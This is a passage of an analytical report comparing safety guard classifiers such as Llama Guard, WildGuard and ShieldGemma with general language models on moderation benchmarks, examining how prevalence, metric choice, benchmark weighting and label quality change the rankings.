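Kang and colleagues also report results for individual rules, which suggest that the detectors don't cover some categories of harm. On texts based on Instagram's rules, the detectors averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. The same method produced both sets of texts, so style probably doesn't explain the gap. Developers can narrow such gaps by covering more harms. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 4.5 to 69.2, and the average over 23 categories roughly doubled to 60.5. F1 on hate speech, which Llama Guard 3 already handled well, fell from 77.7 to 73.4 in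 Llama Guard 4.

Most of the detectors also tended to miss harmful text rather than wrongly flag safe text. On social media they averaged a precision of 70% and a recall of 48%, even though the safe texts covered the same subjects as the unsafe ones.

### A social network's policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* offers a fairer comparison because it gives the same policy to a guard and to the general model it came from. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky: 1,000 drawn at random, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, 1,000 similar posts that the service had not labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two researchers labelled every post and a third settled disagreements (kappa 0.81). Many posts include images, so the benchmark doesn't test text alone.

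Bluesky's labels cover pornography, nudity, graphic images, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. The full policy in the prompt was about 3,000 words long. The researchers gave Llama Guard 4 its own categories in one run and Bluesky's policy in another.

| All figures in % (F1 ×100) | Random posts: F1 | Random posts: precision | Random posts: recall | Labelled posts: recall | Organisations' posts flagged |
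|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 14 | 9 | 42 | 53 | 15.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 24 | 16 | 50 | 61 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 44 | 30 | 83 | 96 | 2.0 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 13 | 7 | 96 | 97 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 35 | 22 | 88 | 96 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Bluesky's policy | 41 | 31 | 58 | 98 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky's policy | 60 | 55 | 67 | 97 | 0 |

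Using its own categories, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of the organisations' posts, none of which the researchers considered unsafe, and missed almost half of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had labelled. Changing the threshold could not have fixed both kinds of error.

Including Bluesky's policy in the prompt cut the guard's false alarms on organisations' posts by about 70% and raised recall a little. The researchers conclude that the guard can't be steered by prompting, which is a little too strong given that improvement. Their headline comparison of 14 with 44 also mixes two policies. The fair comparison, with Bluesky's policy in both prompts, is 24 with 44.

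That gap is informative because Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, so the two models share most of their general training. If Llama Guard 4 had lost only to Gemini 3.5, the cause could have been Google's stronger underlying model. Scout judged the same posts by the same rules and applied the policy much better, so the policy contained enough information for a closely related model to use. Something Meta did to turn Scout into a guard must have weakened its ability to apply the policy. The cause could be the safety training or the pruning Meta did to make the model smaller, and this test can't separate the two.

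A second pair is Shieldstral and the Mistral model it came from. Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, yet it flagged 34% of random posts, while the Mistral model flagged 10%. Shieldstral caught slightly more of the harmful posts than the Mistral model did, but 93% of its flags on the random posts were wrong. Its problem is its threshold for calling a post harmful, whereas Llama Guard 4 also fails to recognise many violations.

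The published recall figures for random posts are all consistent with a total of only 24 unsafe posts, so a single post changes recall by about 4 points. The labelled posts are better evidence for the gap in recall because most of them are unsafe. With the same policy, Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of the unsafe posts in that set and Llama 4 Scout caught 96%. F1 on the labelled posts is less useful because a detector that flagged every post would score about 91, and the best models score only 92.

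The frontier models weren't reliable either. On random posts, more than two thirds of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong, and it missed about four in ten unsafe posts. Its F1 score was below the 52 reached by Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.5 did best, but almost half of its flags were wrong. It still far outperformed Bluesky's existing service, which made no false flags on random posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 22.

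When the general models received only the names and short descriptions of the labels, they flagged far more random posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules came from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators follow.

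### Documented chatbot failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gaps between guards and general models. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 for which a substantial part of the conversation was public. In one, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. For each incident, GPT-4o drafted a corrected version with a harmless answer, and the researchers edited it.

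| | Failures caught (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) | F1 (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 | 21.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 | 46.2 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 | 53.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 | 57.1 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 | 91.6 |

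(The false-positive rates printed in the paper are really the share of flags that were wrong. For Llama Guard the paper gives 29%, but 12 of 68 is 18%.)

Ordinary guards would have missed many of the failures in this test, but the results don't establish that general models are that much better at detecting harm, because the general models had more information. Le Jeune and colleagues gave the general models the benchmark's own list of ten hazards and had them consider the whole conversation, while the guards applied their own policies, mostly to the last message or turn.

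Many of the failures also involve content that guards aren't designed to detect. More than a third of the reviewed incidents involved misinformation, and others involved a chatbot that promised free products or insulted its own company. A guard with no rule against these will pass them, however capable it is. Even a guard with such a rule may lack the information needed to recognize a false claim or a breach of company policy.

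LangChain's evaluator prompts a general model, but without the full conversation and apparently without the list of hazards. It caught 47 failures, more than any of the guards in the table and fewer than the three general models with the full prompt. This suggests that the extra information accounts for part of those three models' lead, though the difference could also come from the underlying model. Running Llama Guard with the benchmark's hazard list would have helped settle this, but the comparison didn't include that test.

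GPT-4o may have passed the corrected answers more readily because it had drafted them. That can't be the main reason for the general models' success, since Claude raised even fewer false alarms. The more famous incidents may also have appeared in the models' training data. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the collection is too small to treat as a quantitative benchmark. The gap of a few points between GPT-4o and Claude isn't meaningful, but the difference between 29 failures caught and 60 is far too large to be chance.

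### Permissive rules and rare harms

General models also struggle when a platform allows language they would normally flag. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 general models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. Each set lists what the platform forbids and permits everything else. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for chat during video-game tournaments forbid insults about gender but allow most others.

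GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues think that the models flag offensive words even when the rules permit them. This is plausible, but precision would probably have fallen anyway, because the gaming rules are more lenient about insults, the most common violation in the data, and so far fewer texts break them. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has a precision of 89% when half the texts are forbidden, but only 67% when a fifth are. False-positive rates for each set of rules would show how much of the drop comes from the models flagging offensive texts that the rules permit.

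A second test asked the models to name every violation in 1,400 texts, many of which break several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 79 when Dong and colleagues pooled all the labels, which gives common violations the most weight, but 54 when they weighted every category equally. The models tended to catch insults but miss rarer harms in the same text, such as drug abuse or discrimination against disabled people. An operator that blocks all harmful texts would still block these because of the insult, but a platform that permits insults could miss the only reason to remove a post.

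Three general models produced most of *GMP*'s labels, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, was also among the best performers in the test, so its score may be too high. The benchmark includes no guard classifiers, so it doesn't show whether they would handle permissive rules better or worse. For six of the general models, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 under the four sets of rules by 3 points but barely changed how well they named violations.

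## What changes when the labels, the metric or the mix of benchmarks changes

Detectors rank differently from test to test partly because the texts differ. But rankings can also change when every verdict stays the same, because they depend on which benchmarks go into the average, how common harmful content is in them, which metric the tester reports, and whose labels count as correct. Many of the published leads of guard classifiers over general models are smaller than the differences these factors make.

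### Choosing and weighting the benchmarks

Rao and colleagues' results show a different model performing best on each of three prompt benchmarks when only Llama Guard 2, GPT-4 and WildGuard are compared.

| F1 on prompts | Items | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | **76.1** | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 47.1 | 68.3 | **70.8** |
| HarmBench | 239 | 94.0 | **100** | 98.9 |

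Any of these three detectors could rank first in a paper that compared only them on a single benchmark, depending on the benchmark. With two benchmarks, the winner depends on how the tester weights them.

| Average F1 | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, equal weight | 61.6 | 69.4 | **71.5** |
| ToxicChat and HarmBench, equal weight | 70.6 | 84.2 | **84.9** |
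| OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, equal weight | 85.1 | 85.3 | **85.5** |
| OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, weighted by items | **78.3** | 74.2 | 75.4 |

WildGuard has the highest score in every equal-weight average because it isn't last on any of the three benchmarks, although its lead on the third pair is negligible. Weighting each item equally instead gives OpenAI Moderation seven times the weight of HarmBench and moves Llama Guard 2 from last place to first.

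Rao and colleagues weight benchmarks equally, while Liu and colleagues weight them by number of items, which gives ToxicChat 41% of the weight in their prompt average. GPT-4o with chain of thought and WildGuard tie at 78.0 when weighted by items, but WildGuard leads 86.6 to 83.7 when the same scores are weighted equally. Equal weighting also shrinks GuardReasoner 8B's lead over WildGuard from 3.1 points to 0.3, because most of that lead comes from ToxicChat, which GuardReasoner had trained on.

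Neither way of averaging the benchmark scores is clearly right, and the separate scores are more useful than either average. Weighting by items favours the benchmark with the most texts, while equal weighting counts the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests as much as ToxicChat's 2,853.

### How common harm is

F1 depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. If π is the share of harmful items, R the recall and FPR the false-positive rate, then

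F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table shows the results for two hypothetical detectors on 1,000 items. Detector A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Detector B flags less, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02.

| Harmful items | A: caught | A: false alarms | A: F1 | B: caught | B: false alarms | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (7%, as in ToxicChat) | 67 | 93 | 0.58 | 56 | 19 | **0.77** |
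| 550 (55%, as in BeaverTails) | 523 | 45 | **0.94** | 440 | 9 | 0.88 |

B wins easily when harm is rare, because A's false alarms outnumber its correct flags. When more than half the items are harmful, A wins because it has fewer benign items to flag by mistake and B's misses count for more. A overtakes B when about 29% of items are harmful, so the two would almost tie on OpenAI Moderation, where 31% of texts are harmful.

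NVIDIA's two versions of Llama Guard, Defensive and the more lenient Permissive, show the same pattern. In Bassani and Sanchez's results, Defensive leads on BeaverTails by 77.8 to 75.5, and Permissive leads on ToxicChat by 67.8 to 57.7. The two benchmarks also differ in their texts and labelling rules, so prevalence probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Defensive scored 70.0 on the hand-labelled ToxicChat messages that Rao and colleagues used and 57.7 on GuardBench's larger version of the dataset, which adds about 2,200 harmless messages. The original Llama Guard, which flags fewer messages, fell only from 61.6 to 56.1. If the two teams ran the guards in much the same way, the added messages cut Defensive's lead from 8.4 points to 1.6.

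Harm may be rarer still in a chatbot's real traffic. At a prevalence of 1%, detector A's F1 would be 0.16 and B's 0.42, though neither detector has become worse. Recall and the false-positive rate stay about the same when prevalence changes, as long as the texts are similar, so an operator can use them to estimate how a detector will perform on its own traffic. The operator can't do this from a published F1 score unless the paper also gives recall or the false-positive rate.

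### F1, F2 and the area under a curve

Bassani and Sanchez left AU-PRC out of GuardBench because they found it favours precision over recall. The underlying problem is that AU-PRC measures only how well a guard ranks texts, while an operator who uses its yes-or-no verdicts also depends on where the threshold is set.

ShieldGemma 2B is an extreme case. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 6.9 from its verdicts. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead computed AUROC, which also covers all thresholds, from the probability of the model's first token. On 1,500 ToxicChat messages, ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.862 and WildGuard 0.963. ShieldGemma 2B therefore ranks these messages fairly well, and most of the reason for its low F1 must be its default threshold.

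Changing the metric can also shrink a large gap to almost nothing. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard leads OpenAI's moderation service by 36 points of F1 in Rao and colleagues' test, but by only 4 points of AU-PRC in Inan and colleagues' test. The two teams may have used different parts of ToxicChat, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

Bassani and Sanchez's choice of metric makes sense for operators who will use a guard without adjusting it. AU-PRC is more useful for operators who have labelled examples of their own traffic and can use them to set a threshold.

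F1 also treats precision and recall as equally important, which is a choice too. F2 gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for chatbot responses to nine kinds of prompt, most of them jailbreak attacks. Three annotators labelled 850 responses. One system tested is gpt-oss-20b, a general OpenAI model with public weights, set up as several agents that vote on each response. Another is gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI built to apply whatever policy the operator supplies.

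| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.6 | 94.2 | 86.9 | **91.1** |
| gpt-oss-20b, agents voting | 89.4 | 90.7 | **90.1** | 90.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

WildGuard ranks last by F1 but first by F2, so an operator who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms would prefer it, though only by a small margin. There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Each detector's scores are identical for two of the nine kinds of prompt, so one set is probably a copy of the other, and the safeguard model's prompt followed the same MLCommons policy the annotators used.

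### Benchmarks with nothing harmless in them

On a benchmark where every item is harmful, a detector can improve its score by flagging more items. In GuardBench, NVIDIA's Defensive guard has higher recall than its Permissive guard on all 19 datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but Permissive has the higher F1 on seven of the nine English prompt sets that also contain harmless items.

Rao and colleagues found that no earlier open guard outperformed GPT-4 on an average that includes two such sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Without those two sets, NVIDIA's Permissive guard averages 76.9, above GPT-4's 74.4, and WildGuard still comes first with 77.4. The Permissive guard beats GPT-4 on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation but trails it by 1.5 points on AegisSafetyTest, the third remaining set, so its training on data from the same source as AegisSafetyTest doesn't explain its lead.

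### How far the labellers agree

All these scores treat the benchmark's labels as correct. For WildGuardTest, Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 46% of the prompts harmful, two annotators who guessed at that rate would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.55 then means that any two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. Only 17% of responses are harmful, so chance agreement is higher there, at 72%, and a kappa of 0.50 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of responses. (Both estimates ignore the few "unsure" answers.)

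A low kappa doesn't always mean that people disagreed often. In Suleymanov and colleagues' data, all the annotators agreed on 92% of the responses to one attack and 64% of the responses to another, but the kappas are close, at 0.53 and 0.48. When harm is rare, annotators can also agree on most messages overall but disagree often about the harmful ones. ToxicChat's labellers disagreed on 3.9% of messages in their trial round, but only 7.2% of the messages were toxic.

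Using the majority label from three annotators removes many individual mistakes. If the errors were independent, agreement of 78% would mean that each annotator was wrong on about 13% of prompts and the majority on between 4% and 5%, or around 80 of WildGuardTest's prompts. But annotators tend to mislabel the same ambiguous prompts, so the majority may be wrong more often than this. After the majority vote, Rao and colleagues corrected some labels by hand.

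A label error rate of a few percent would be ordinary. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites earlier research that found an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including the image collection ImageNet. Correcting those labels changed the ranking of models.

Ji and colleagues list repeat annotations of the same BeaverTails question-answer pair as separate items, and later papers treat these differently. Bassani and Sanchez merged them into 11,088 pairs with majority labels. Rao and colleagues drew 3,021 items from a test split of 33,400, about three times the number of merged pairs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) drew a different 2,000 items from a split of the same size. Neither of the last two papers mentions merging annotations, so many of the labels in their samples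 probably reflect a single crowdworker's opinion.

Scoring against single labels would limit how high a detector can score. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 81.68% of the time, which suggests that a single label differs from the consensus about one time in ten. A detector that matched the consensus perfectly would then score an F1 of only about 91 on Rao and colleagues' sample. BeaverDam, the guard trained on BeaverTails, scored 89.9. The GuardBench results fit this explanation, since all five guards that both teams tested scored 1.5 to 3.7 points higher with majority labels.

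### Correcting the labels

Liu and colleagues rechecked some of the labels in the benchmarks they had used, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Three people with master's degrees in technical subjects relabelled items that GuardReasoner had got wrong, after seeing its verdicts and explanations. They agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority decided the rest.

| F1, original → corrected labels | Llama Guard 3 8B | GPT-4o, chain of thought | GuardReasoner 8B |
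|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.7 → 77.7 | 76.8 → 77.8 | 72.0 → 83.4 |
| ToxicChat | 53.1 → 54.7 | 73.4 → 77.9 | 78.8 → 90.0 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 76.2 → 78.6 | 82.8 → 87.3 | 89.2 → 94.2 |

On OpenAI Moderation the order reverses completely. Llama Guard 3 goes from first to last, and GuardReasoner from last to first.

The relabelling could only raise GuardReasoner's score, because reviewers checked only the items it had got wrong, and each changed label turned an error into a correct answer. The same changes could raise or lower any other detector's score. Nobody checked whether GuardReasoner had got other items right by luck or by sharing a mistake with the original labellers. The reviewers had also just read an argument for GuardReasoner's verdict, which would tend to sway them on borderline items. GuardReasoner's average lead over GPT-4o on prompts grew from 3.1 points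 to 8.6 under the new labels, but this isn't evidence that it is the better detector.

The corrections are better evidence about the benchmarks. The change in F1 implies that the reviewers overturned between 48% and 59% of GuardReasoner's apparent errors on ToxicChat, depending on whether they were false alarms or misses. The range is 35% to 49% on OpenAI Moderation and 25% to 30% on BeaverTails, where GuardReasoner's F1 rose from 87.6 to 91.0. The explanations must have caused some of those reversals. But Llama Guard 3, which had no part in the review, also improved on ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and BeaverTails, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 2.6 points on BeaverTails. If the new labels had only reflected GuardReasoner's quirks, other detectors should not have improved so consistently.

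Suleymanov and colleagues looked for mislabelled items in a similar way, using their own detector, CourtGuard, in which copies of a general model argue for and against a verdict and cite a written policy. In one of their examples, from a set of jailbreak attempts called JailJudge, the labellers had marked as safe a response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. Suleymanov and colleagues call this an error because the MLCommons policy forbids false information presented as fact. That is a fair reading of the policy, but the original labellers may have been applying a different one. If so, the label reflects a disagreement about what to forbid more than a mistake.

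A fairer audit would relabel a random sample of all the items, with reviewers who couldn't see how any detector had classified them. None of these papers did that for ToxicChat or BeaverTails.

### Whether a lead of one or two points means anything

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which texts happened to be in the test. Few of the papers report how much scores vary for this reason, but Li and colleagues estimated it by resampling each test set 500 times with replacement. WildGuard's AUROC on 1,500 ToxicChat messages had a 95% interval of 0.952 to 0.974. ShieldGemma 2B's interval on only 225 XSTest prompts was much wider, from 0.734 to 0.859.

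For F1 there is a rough formula, which assumes that precision and recall are about equal:

standard error = √( F × (1 − F) × (2 − F) / (2H) )

F is the F1 score as a fraction and H is the number of harmful items. The formula doesn't include the number of benign items, so a test with thousands of texts can still give an imprecise F1 score if few of them are harmful. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. The table applies the formula to WildGuard's scores.

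| | Harmful items | WildGuard's F1 | Rough 95% interval | Lead over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, all prompts | 810 | 88.9 | 87.3–90.5 | +1.0 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 341 | 85.5 | 82.7–88.3 | +3.9 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 233 | 89.4 | 86.5–92.3 | +5.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 72.1 | 69.0–75.2 | +1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 362 | 70.8 | 67.0–74.6 | +2.5 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 299 | 75.4 | 71.5–79.3 | −1.9 |

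GPT-4's score falls outside WildGuard's interval only on the adversarial prompts and AegisSafetyTest. WildGuard's training data matched those two tests most closely, so its leads there are probably real but are weak evidence of how it would compare with GPT-4 on other texts.

These intervals are somewhat too wide for comparing the two detectors, because both judged the same items and a hard item is often hard for both. Whether a difference is significant depends on how many items only one of them got right. WildGuard's one-point lead on all of WildGuardTest's prompts is a difference of about 16 errors, roughly 180 for WildGuard and 196 for GPT-4. That difference would be statistically significant only if the two shared more than about 85% of their errors. Rao and colleagues don't report the overlap, but 85% would be high for two such different models.

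The same caution applies when a general model scores higher. CourtGuard, running on gpt-oss-20b, has an F1 of 84.5 and WildGuard has 83.4 over all 1,785 items in Suleymanov and colleagues' eight benchmarks. With 817 harmful items, the interval is about 2 points either way.

Label errors add to this uncertainty, and a larger test doesn't reduce them. If about 80 of WildGuardTest's prompts were mislabeled before the review, and it caught only some of them, the remaining errors could easily outnumber the 16 prompts that separate WildGuard from GPT-4.
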